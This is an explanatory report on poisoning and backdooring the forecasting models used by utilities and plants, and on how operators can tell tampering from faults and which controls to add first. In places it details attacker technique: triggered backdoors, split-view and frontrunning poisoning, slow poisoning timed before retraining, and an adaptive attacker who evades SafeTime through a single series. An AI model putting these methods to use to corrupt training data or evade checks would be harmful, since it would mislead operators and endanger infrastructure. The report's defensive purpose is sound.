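In the file of 100 zones, SafeTime would first look for moments when a zone's load moves unusually for the time of day. It then checks whether the shapes around those moments resemble each other more than they resemble the same hours on other days. This separates the attacker's drop, which appears only at the chosen times, from an ordinary evening rise. Next it finds which zones share the pattern and checks that predictions from the unsuspected zones don't account for it. Finally, it replaces all the target values in the flagged zones with estimates from the unflagged zones. It leaves the inputs unchanged, so the wobble now comes before an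 ordinary load, and the model learns that the wobble doesn't predict a drop.

To measure success, the researchers calculated how often a triggered forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the truth, then subtracted the same model's rate without the trigger. They call the difference the implanted effect, and for BackTime it averaged 0.644 (0.795 − 0.151).

In tests across five datasets, six model designs and four published attacks, SafeTime reduced implanted effects from as high as 0.998 to at most 0.096, except for one combination of attack and model, where the effect was still 0.124. The average effect of the BackTime attack fell to 0.013 with SafeTime, compared with 0.181 with TimeGuard in the same tests. SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 attacked series in the main tests. SafeTime took less than 15 minutes per dataset on one processor core.

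The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew exactly how SafeTime worked and could test each poisoned file against it. This attacker nearly always failed when poisoning many series, but succeeded by poisoning only the one series out of 96 that SafeTime had missed. That backdoor had an effect of 0.565 before the defence and 0.559 after it. Being limited to one sensor out of 96 would greatly hinder an attacker who wants to disrupt traffic across a city, but a single series may be enough to distort one utility's load forecast.

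SafeTime also needs many related series. On a clean weather dataset with only 21 series, it wrongly flagged eight. Replacing their values raised forecast error by 4.4% on average and by 37% for one model design. A plant with a dozen instruments on one machine might have the same problem.

### Datasets that change after publication

A dataset can be poisoned after its publisher checks it but before a company downloads it. NSA's May 2025 guidance describes two ways this can happen to very large web datasets.

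Some datasets are only lists of links to files on other people's websites. When a site's owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different files at the old addresses. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because later users download different files from the ones the publisher saw. NSA reports that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

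In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker alters a source just before a scheduled copy is made. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, publishes a snapshot of its contents twice a month at known times. A false edit made just before the snapshot can end up in the permanent copy before other editors remove it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Neither method fits most industrial datasets well, because these are usually single files in an archive, not lists of links or pages that strangers can edit. For example, the ESA measurements are in the Zenodo repository, and the electricity data that Obioma and colleagues used comes from a university archive. The expired-domain problem could still affect a dataset or pretrained model whose download script points to the website of a finished research project or a defunct company. Comparing the file's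 hash, a short code computed from its contents, with one the publisher recorded earlier would reveal that the file had been replaced.

The same timing problem could arise inside the utility. If a scheduled job exports the historian's data at 2 AM every Sunday, someone with write access could change the values at 1:55 and restore them at 2:05. The training set would keep the false values, but anyone who checked the historian on Monday would find nothing wrong. The NSA advises snapshot publishers to vary the order of copying or to freeze edits long enough for a review, and either measure would make this attack harder too.

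For pretrained models, NSA suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certificate covers only known problems, so a developer who trained on the file of 100 zones without noticing the wobble could sign it honestly.

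## How can an operator tell tampering from a fault?

The temperature reading from the official thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris suddenly jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by about 5 °C on the evening of April 15. Each jump set the day's highest temperature, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Those highs decided bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. Traders had staked roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day drew more than double the usual amount for Paris.

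France's weather service, Météo-France, had technicians inspect the station and then filed a police complaint about tampering. It based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of sensor data, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. A spokesperson declined to give details.

Most of the public evidence concerns April 15. The temperature peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9, then rose to 21.9 within 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time, according to Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who certifies weather data for insurance policies and was among those who reported the anomaly. The French firm Bubblemaps found no such jump at any other station in the area, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*.

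The temperature didn't jump at other stations, which makes a real warm spell unlikely, but a broken thermometer would also affect only one station. The drop in humidity makes a broken thermometer less likely. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding water lowers a relative humidity of 60% to about 44%, whereas a loose wire in a thermometer wouldn't normally affect the humidity sensor. So something probably warmed the air around the instruments. Exhaust from a parked vehicle might do that by accident, though it would be quite a coincidence on two evenings with heavy betting.

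| Observation | Real weather | Broken thermometer | Harmless heat source | Deliberate heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes | Very unusual | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| No rise at nearby stations | Very unusual | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Humidity falls at the same time | Possible | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Two jumps on days of heavy betting | Coincidence | Coincidence | Coincidence | Expected |

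The bets also looked odd. NPR reports that one trader bet $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398, which implies a market probability of only about 0.6%. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake, and the account was later deleted by the trader. DL News reports that on April 6 an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 with a $735 bet.

Investigators have made little public since then. The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer came from online forums, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) noted in April that nobody had confirmed the cause. Météo-France's statement did not mention betting, according to The Connexion's *Are French weather forecasts being manipulated as part of a betting scam?* The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on May 4 and gave it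 to France's Office for Combating Cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the national gambling regulator. In July, ANJ wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". It also said the case showed that Polymarket did not check its users' identities, which could make the winners hard to trace.

If someone did tamper with the thermometer, they were apparently trying to influence a bet, not a model, so any effect on a model would be contamination rather than poisoning. That effect could still matter to a utility, because one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot day can add hundreds of megawatts to a city's demand (Crosier, 2026, *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*). A model trained on daily highs from Charles de Gaulle would pair April 15's load with a temperature 3.1 °C above the afternoon peak.

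### The odds that an anomaly is tampering

Most anomalies have ordinary causes, and an operator has to account for that when weighing evidence of tampering. Suppose plants record a million anomalies, of which 100 are caused by tampering. A sign that appears in half of the tampering cases but only 0.5% of the others is 100 times likelier under tampering. It would still appear in about 5,000 anomalies with ordinary causes and only 50 cases of tampering, so an anomaly with this sign has about a 1% chance of being tampering.

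A second sign of the same strength, independent of the first, would appear in 25 of the 50 tampering cases and about 25 of the 5,000 harmless ones. The chance is now about 50%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 100 \times 100 \approx 1$$

The first number is the starting odds of tampering, and each 100 is the strength of one sign. A third independent sign would raise the chance of tampering to about 99%.

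This reasoning depends on the two signs being independent. The jump in temperature and the fall in humidity at the airport could both come from the same warm air, whatever its source. If half of the 5,000 harmless cases with the first sign also show the second, there are 25 cases of tampering and 2,500 harmless ones. The chance of tampering is still 1%, even with both signs.

The starting odds also vary by instrument, because few people can profit from tampering with a pump's vibration sensor, while strangers can now bet large sums on a thermometer's readings. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that climate and weather betting on Kalshi, another such exchange, had grown 500% in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually. If 1 in 100 anomalies at a station used for betting were tampering, a single sign of strength 100 would raise the chance to about 50%. An operator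 who starts from those higher odds shouldn't count the existence of bets again as evidence, though an unusually large stake just before the jump could still count.

These figures are only illustrative, since an operator rarely knows the true rate of tampering. But if a conclusion holds at both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the exact rate doesn't matter much.

### Are sudden changes more suspicious?

NSA and its partner agencies say that abrupt changes suggest an attacker and gradual ones suggest drift, reasoning that attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly. If 90% of attacks and 30% of harmless anomalies are abrupt, an attack is three times as likely as a harmless anomaly to be abrupt. Seeing an abrupt change would then raise the chance that an anomaly is an attack from, say, 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. But if attackers usually work slowly and only 20% of attacks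 are abrupt, an abrupt change makes an attack slightly less likely.

The Paris readings fit the agencies' rule, but someone betting on a daily high needs only one false reading. An attacker who wants to change a model usually needs many false records that pass repeated checks, and so has more reason to go slowly.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated slow poisoning attack on a detector that learned the normal traffic of a large computer network and retrained every week. The attacker added a little extra traffic at first and slightly more each week, so each new model accepted a higher level as normal. By the end, the detector was much more likely to miss a real attack. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" attack, an idea Kravchik and Shabtai later tested on industrial sensors. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a detector that limits the influence of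 extreme records, and the poisoning affected it much less.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can move a simple detector. The detector averages $n$ past records and accepts any new one within a distance $r$ of the average. If it keeps all its old records, then $i$ false records placed at the edge of the accepted range can shift the average by about

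$$r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

With 1,000 past records and a limit of 10 MW, shifting the average by 30 MW takes about 19,100 false records, or more than two years at one an hour. If the detector instead drops old data as it adds new data, each false record can move the average by about 0.01 MW, so 3,000 records are enough, which takes 125 days. Frequent retraining on recent data can therefore speed up slow poisoning.

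True records pull the average back. If only 5% of new records are false, the average shift can't exceed about 10 × 0.05/0.95, or 0.53 MW. But someone who controls the export meter can falsify every reading in its series, which may leave no true records to limit the shift.

Comparing each week's load with a fixed earlier week makes slow changes easier to see. Suppose false readings raise the recorded load by a further 2 MW each week, and an alarm sounds when the load on similar days is more than 10 MW above the comparison week. The false readings will never set off the alarm if each week is compared with the one before, but they will in the sixth week if the comparison is always with the last week before they began. Genuine growth of 2 MW a week would also set it off, so the alarm alone can't identify the cause.

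Many harmless changes are abrupt. A broken cable can send a reading straight to zero, a new meter can differ from the old one by several megawatts, and a repair can make the reading jump back to the correct value. The NSA's list of causes of drift includes a company merger, which can change how people use a system almost overnight.

An operator can help distinguish tampering from a fault by comparing the timestamps on readings with the times the historian stored them. Someone could backfill values that drift slowly over three summers, writing them all within a minute. The readings would look like those from an ageing meter, but their storage times would all fall within that minute. A reconnecting collector also stores old readings in a burst, but normally only those from the hours it was offline.

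### What an operator can check

Comparing related sensors helps locate a problem but often doesn't reveal its cause. If one meter differs from its neighbours, the problem is probably in that meter or its surroundings, but it could be either tampering or a fault. Several sensors going wrong together might suggest a coordinated attack, but they might also share a power supply or a misconfigured gateway. The operator should therefore check what the affected sensors have in common before counting each one as separate evidence.

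The number of affected sites can also help an operator tell tampering from a fault. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *French Supermarket Hack* (2026) described how attackers had reportedly sabotaged equipment, rather than training data, by altering refrigeration controllers at French supermarkets. They extended some defrost cycles to eight hours, which delayed alarms, and hundreds of shops had to discard food. Freezers have to defrost anyway, so a long cycle in one shop could pass for a wrong setting. A wrong setting is less likely to explain the same change in many shops, but a faulty software update can also reach every shop at once. In this case, CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says* (2026) reports that, according to the Paris prosecutor's office, investigators had found the attack served Iran.

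Maintenance and access logs can connect a change to a person or a job. If a technician opened the export meter's cabinet an hour before its readings fell, a calibration mistake is the obvious explanation. But a saboteur could wait for a scheduled visit so that tampering would look like such a mistake. An edit may also appear to come hours before the login that made it possible if one log uses local time and another uses universal time. If someone could reach a sensor without logging in, an empty log is weak evidence against tampering.

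Comparing copies of the data can narrow down where a value changed. Suppose the control room's historian shows exports of 200 MW for a past hour, and the business copy shows 150. The value probably changed after it left the plant, so replacing the meter wouldn't help. But the difference could also be a genuine correction that reached only one copy. Compression can leave small differences too, so an operator might ignore gaps within 2 MW, but a gap of 50 MW needs an explanation. Even if all the copies agree, they may contain the same false reading from the meter.

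False values that arrive just before retraining look suspicious because operators have the least time to notice them. How strongly this timing suggests an attack depends on the retraining schedule. If a model retrains every seven days, one in seven random anomalies will fall in the last 24 hours before retraining. Even if attackers always chose that day, the timing would be only seven times more likely under an attack than under a random fault. With retraining every 30 days, it could be up to 30 times more likely. If the utility also does weekly maintenance the night before retraining, ordinary mistakes will cluster then too.

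A benefit to someone is weak evidence of tampering because, although it points to a possible motive, almost any error benefits somebody. If the load forecast is 14 MW too high, a generator owner may sell more power whether the cause is a rival's sabotage, the owner's own tampering or an overheated meter. Tampering is also possible when nobody obviously benefits, because an angry employee may want only to cause trouble.

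The Paris bets show that winnings can be misleading evidence of tampering. Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets* reports that three accounts made more than $280,000 on April 15 by betting that the temperature would reach 19 °C. That is far more than the $21,398 win that attracted so much attention. But the station had already recorded 18.8 °C that afternoon, so someone could expect 19 °C without knowing about a later jump. The trader who made $21,398 had also bet on the weather in Seoul and Toronto, as a regular weather gambler might.

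To help tell tampering from a fault, an operator can check whether anyone acted on the error before it became visible. A power trader who bought heavily an hour before a false forecast came out would deserve more attention than one who profited afterwards. Similarly, when people bet on a temperature reading, the size and timing of a bet are better evidence of cheating than a win, because somebody wins whatever the thermometer shows. If 1,000 people each place a different bet with a 0.6% chance of winning, about six will win without cheating.

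### Classifying faults and attacks automatically

Some researchers have trained models to tell tampering from faults. Borges Hink, Beaver and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*, used data from a small laboratory power grid with four protective relays, which disconnect a line when something goes wrong. The dataset covered 37 scenarios: 28 attacks, eight natural events such as short circuits and line maintenance, and one period of normal operation. In some attacks, the attacker changed measurements to imitate a short circuit.

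The researchers compared several learning methods and several ways of grouping the scenarios. The most promising approach sorted events into attacks, natural events and normal operation by learning sets of if-then rules and combining them. Twelve of the models' 128 inputs were not electrical measurements but came from control-panel logs, relay logs and alerts from intrusion-detection software. These inputs make the task easier than judging from the measurements alone, but the result then depends on logs that an operator may not keep and an intruder may be able to alter.

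A laboratory score can also overstate how useful such a classifier would be at a plant. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of attacks and 95% of natural events would mislabel 5% of natural events as attacks. If attacks outnumber natural events 28 to 8, as they did in the scenarios, about 98.5% of the events it labels as attacks would be real attacks. If only 1 in 10,000 anomalies is an attack, that share falls to about 0.2%.

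The classifier could still help staff decide which anomalies to examine first. Of a million anomalies, it would flag about 50,000, including 95 of the 100 attacks. But staff would have to examine more than 500 flagged cases for each attack.

Another limit is that the researchers chose the attacks and faults. A plant has its own ageing equipment and repair habits, and a classifier that wasn't trained on failing gateways may label one an attack. Real attackers can also study the classifier and imitate events it labels as faults. These models classify grid events as they happen, so a false failure code in an old work order or a summer of backfilled historian data might leave none of the electrical patterns they learned.

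### Repairs and evidence

When a meter has failed, the operator can repair it, correct or exclude the bad readings, and retrain the model. After an attack, the same steps may destroy evidence. Recalibrating the meter erases its false settings, and overwriting the stored values removes the pattern that might show which hours the attacker chose.

Staff often won't know the cause for days, so their first steps should suit both tampering and a fault. Staff can stop the next retraining, return to a model trained before the anomaly, and save the readings, settings and logs before anyone starts a repair. A hash of each saved file lets investigators check later whether anyone has changed it. If safety is at risk, the repair has to come first, but a technician can still photograph the instrument and keep the parts.

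Saving a few files makes sense even when the chance of tampering is 1%, because nobody can recover a log after the system has overwritten it. Suspending an employee's access on a 1% suspicion would be much harder to justify, since about 99 of 100 such suspicions would be wrong.

To keep training data clean, NSA guidance says that "suspicious data should not be stored", but an investigator needs that data. The operator can keep it for the investigator and out of training by moving it to separate storage that the training scripts cannot read.

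If the cause is an attack, the operator also needs to check data beyond the readings that first looked wrong. If a training database fails its certificate check, the NSA recommends a comprehensive audit to find any other changes. In the Paris case, the Irish Examiner reported that the same station's readings had been used to settle bets since March, so investigators would have reason to examine quieter days as well as the two large jumps.

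For a historian, the search might start with the account that made the false change. Suppose the utility's 500 manual corrections a year all come from one shared account, and an intruder had its password for 60 days. Staff would need to check the 82 or so corrections made in that time, most of them probably genuine. They would also have to look for changes to formulas and tag names, find every copy of the altered data, and list the models trained on it. If a meter has simply failed, they can usually limit the search to that meter's readings and the values calculated from them.

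Changing the data source doesn't remove suspect readings that have already been collected. Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a thermometer at Le Bourget airport on April 19, but the Irish Examiner reports that it neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the bets. A utility that switched stations would still have the readings from the evening of April 15 in its training set until someone removed them.

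## Which entry points should be closed first, and how?

No public record appears to confirm that anyone has poisoned an industrial forecasting model. A utility therefore has to choose what to protect first without knowing how often such attacks happen or where they usually start.

MITRE ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK, is the main catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and CISA advises plant owners to use both when they assess threats. According to the ATLAS entry *Poison Training Data*, an attacker can either compromise a supplier of data or models, or break into the system and alter the data there.

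ATLAS had only 31 case studies of all kinds from 2020 to about May 2025, according to Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one. One poisoning case, from 2020, concerns antivirus data. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced many of the samples to a popular virus-sharing platform. The four prominent cases that Hershkovitz presents are not industrial either. They concern a Microsoft chatbot, web data such as Wikipedia, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a research study on doses of the drug warfarin.

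Reports on industrial attacks would probably miss a poisoned forecast. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 the year before, and attributes most of them to ransomware. Peterson (2026), an independent specialist, writes in *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025* that the number has stayed very small since 2022. An attack counted only if it was public and caused something like a production delay, an outage or damaged equipment, so a forecast that made a utility buy 14 MW too much power on hot afternoons wouldn't qualify. Even for the attacks that were counted, 65% of the public reports gave too little detail to show how the attack had affected operations.

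The report does include false data from outside sources. Interference with satellite positioning caused a container ship to run aground in the Red Sea, and a 15-year-old broke into an Italian system and changed the routes of oil tankers. A port that trained an arrival model on position data from such periods could end up with contaminated records, although nobody targeted the model.

### Rare, or unnoticed?

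Poisoning may be rare because attackers have easier options. Ginter and colleagues expect even state-backed teams to use the cheapest tools that will work. Someone who controls a historian's server can encrypt it and demand a ransom at once, while a poisoner has to wait until the model is next retrained and may achieve nothing. Ginter and colleagues also doubt that many serious attacks go unreported.

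But a poisoner has good reason to hide the attack. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents for the EU's cybersecurity agency. They note that ransomware gangs often announce their attacks, while reports of espionage typically appear between six months and more than four years late.

Many plants also couldn't recognise an attack. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the industrial security company's annual report, says that 30% of its incident cases began with operational problems that the owners couldn't explain, and that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that in many cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attack was involved. Dragos sells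 monitoring, and its figures come from its own work with clients, so they may not represent the whole industry.

Some cases may be known only privately. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted members exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

The absence of public cases is strong evidence of rarity only if attacks usually become public. If half of them did, the chance of seeing no public case after five attacks would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If only 1 in 100 did, the chance of seeing none after 300 attacks would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The demand-response cases suggest that the attacker's gain matters, because customers distorted baselines to earn money, and some continued for months.

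### A survey with about 780 victims

One survey suggests that poisoning is common. In *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), 26% of 3,001 security professionals in the UK and US said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year, compared with 19% who reported ransomware.

The survey question was which types of security incident the business had experienced in the last 12 months, if any. As printed, it doesn't define data poisoning or cover how anyone confirmed it. Muncaster links the figure to systems that companies build on large language models, so it provides little evidence about load forecasting.

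Some of the other answers are also surprising. In the same survey, 71% said their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year, and reports of authentication breaches rose from 2% to 20% in a year. The earlier survey also covered Australia, which may explain part of that rise.

IO (2025), the compliance software company that commissioned the survey, announced that one in four organisations "fall victim" to poisoning. The security company Vectra AI checked analyst and survey sources but found no figure for how often poisoning happens. Respondents may not know whether it has happened to them. *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* (Alsop, 2026) reports a poll in which 35% of organisations couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI-powered attack. Such attacks use AI and don't necessarily poison it, but poisoning may be at least as hard to recognise.

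### Ranking the entry points

Without reliable attack rates, the utility can compare entry points by what an attacker would need and could achieve. The table below scores each from 1 to 3 on five criteria, with 3 the worst for the utility:

- **Access:** 1 if the attacker needs rare skills, luck or a well-protected login, and 3 if the attacker already has all the access required.
- **Reach:** 1 for part of the new data, and 3 for years of the whole training set.
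- **Duration:** 1 if the effect soon disappears, 2 if false data stops arriving after a repair but stays in the record, and 3 if the change affects every retraining until someone finds it.
- **Lack of trace:** 1 if an alarm would normally sound, 2 if a log or second source could reveal the change, and 3 if the data would look normal.
- **Gain:** 1 if the benefit is small or hard to predict, and 3 if someone pays the attacker directly for the distortion.

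The scores are judgements about the example utility, not measurements. They assume that it has not yet added any of the controls described below.

| Entry point | Access | Reach | Duration | Lack of trace | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning script and training set | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Historian's business copy and exports | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Plant historian | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
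| Large customer's real consumption | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Downloaded dataset or model | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Controllers and gateways | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Weather feed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Export meter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The cleaning script comes first because one edited line can affect every row, and the readings that remain are all still genuine. A downloaded model scores low on access because the attacker has to persuade this utility to use it and then get the trigger into the utility's live data.

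Small differences in the totals mean little, because changing one score could bring the business copy level with the entries at 11. If the utility paid customers for demand response, their gain score would rise to 3 and their total to 12. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them changes the order in the middle but leaves the same two entries at the top and the export meter at the bottom.

The access scores also depend on how well the utility protects its logins. Dragos found compromised remote-access credentials in 73% of all its incident cases to date.

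The top two entry points are on the business network, where staff can make changes without stopping any equipment, so they are a good place to start even if their scores are slightly too high.

### Hashes and append-only records

The utility can compute a hash of each day's readings when they arrive and keep the hash on a separate machine. Three years of data produce 1,095 hashes, and a program can recompute them before each retraining. If someone has altered the readings for every day from June to August in all three years, 276 hashes will no longer match. A hash of the cleaning script will reveal a change to even a single line. The NSA recommends hashes for data in storage and in transit, and a digital signature on each dataset when it arrives.

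An intruder who can also rewrite the list of hashes can hide the change. Linking the hashes makes this harder:

$$h_t = H(d_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $d_t$ is the data added on day $t$, $H$ is the hash function, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous day's hash. Changing the data for a past day changes that day's hash and every later one, so the utility can check the whole record against the latest hash. To do this, it must keep a copy of that hash where an intruder can't reach it, perhaps with an outside auditor.

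An append-only record of corrections needn't take up much space. At 500 corrections a year, it would gain 1,500 entries over three years, compared with about 26,000 hourly loads. The NSA accepts that owners may still need to delete material that is no longer relevant.

These measures also catch accidental overwriting and damaged files, and they work with old plant equipment because they run on office computers. They can't detect a reading that was already false when it arrived.

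### Signing at the source

A device signs a reading by using a secret key to compute a code from the reading. The recipient checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the reading on the way.

The signature proves which device sent the number, but not that the number is true. Similarly, the NSA says that signed records attached to media files can't establish on their own whether the content is true.

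Old equipment is the main obstacle to signing readings at the source. CISA warns that many plants rely on devices without standard data formats or enough computing power. The utility could sign readings at the gateway instead, but that protects them only from the gateway onward. Since the export meter ranks last, the utility could reasonably wait until it needs replacing to buy one that signs its own readings.

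### One-way export

CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. Where data has to reach the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", which are intermediate stores that record what passes through them.

One-way hardware prevents someone on the office network from editing the plant historian. It doesn't protect the business copy, but the utility can compare that copy with the original.

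Ginter, who works for a company that sells one-way gateways, and colleagues relate this design to a 50-year-old security theory called Biba. Under Biba, preventing sabotage requires that less trusted systems not write to important ones, and that important systems not read from less trusted ones that might be compromised. A one-way gateway enforces this at the network boundary, but it doesn't stop staff from scheduling generators based on a forecast made on the business network.

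The hardware goes at the network boundary, so the utility doesn't have to replace old sensors. It may still have to rearrange much of its network, because Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments.

### An independent test set

A model trained on altered historian data will pass a test that uses data from the same historian, because the test set contains the same false loads. The utility therefore needs test data that an intruder in its historian can't change. It could calculate past loads from the neighbouring utility's meter and the generators' own records. A cheaper option is to save a copy of each month's data to storage that nobody can overwrite. This protects against later edits, but not against a meter that was already wrong when the copy was saved.

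The test also needs enough hot days. If honest forecasts on such days typically miss by 30 MW in either direction, the average error over $n$ days will typically be off by $30/\sqrt{n}$. For the 14 MW shift from falsifying the hottest hours of every summer to be twice that size, the utility needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 30}{14}\right)^2 \approx 18.4$$

or 19 hot days, which one summer might provide. To detect the 4.5 MW shift from falsifying the export meter for one summer, it would need 178. This assumes that errors on different days are unrelated. If they tend to go in the same direction, the utility needs more days.

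Independent data is just as useful for catching ordinary faults. A check against it would almost immediately reveal the conversion factor that made forecasts 104 MW too high on a hot day.

### Review before deployment

The NSA says developers need to verify and validate a model each time new data enters it. CISA recommends testing outside the production system first and setting thresholds at which operators return to a method that doesn't use AI.

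The utility could run each retrained model and the current one on the same 50 past days. If any of their forecasts differ by more than 10 MW, someone has to explain why before the new model goes into use. The reviewer shouldn't be the person who trained the model, for the same reason that other powerful changes need two-person approval.

The utility should also compare each new model with a fixed older one, which helps expose slow shifts, as it does with weekly loads. A backdoor would pass both comparisons unless one of the 50 days contained its trigger.

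Weekly retraining would require 52 reviews a year. If a program makes the comparisons and alerts a reviewer only when a forecast exceeds the limit, the reviewer is less likely to start approving models without checking them.

| Control | Main changes it stops | What it misses | Ordinary faults it catches | Difficulty with old equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and append-only records | Later edits to data or scripts | Data that was false on arrival | Overwritten or damaged files | Low |
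| Signing at the source | Changes between device and historian | Warmed sensors, bad calibration, stolen keys | Garbled messages | High |
| One-way export | Edits to plant records from the office | False readings going out; edits to the copy | Accidental edits from the office | Moderate |
| Independent test set | Use of a model trained on altered history | Small shifts; backdoors | Meter drift, wrong units | Moderate, if it needs a second meter |
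| Deployment review | Use of a model whose forecasts change sharply | Shifts below the limit; backdoors | New unit errors, faulty scripts | Low |

### Advice that can backfire

The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, partly by creating small variations of existing records. Creating variations needs care with load data, because if the utility doesn't know which hours are false, it will create variations of those too. Doubling every record in this way leaves the false slope almost unchanged.

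The NSA also recommends removing statistical outliers before training. An automatic filter could delete data from a real heat wave, with the same effect as the insider's rule that rejected every load above 1,050 MW. The utility could instead set such hours aside for a person to check.

### Trying the controls

No published trial appears to have tested any of these controls against the poisoning of a forecasting model in a working plant. Neither agency's guidance includes the controls' costs, and CISA's example of a predictive maintenance project is fictional. The closest evidence comes from experiments on recorded data, such as the tests of TimeGuard and SafeTime.

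The utility can run its own trial without affecting the plant. Staff could copy the historian's data and the cleaning script to a separate computer, alter some of the copied loads, and run the altered data through the usual checks, retraining and review. They should try large and small changes, as well as an ordinary mistake such as a wrong unit. If a 14 MW shift gets through, the review limit may be too loose or the test data may not be independent. The staff who run the checks shouldn't know in advance which records were altered.
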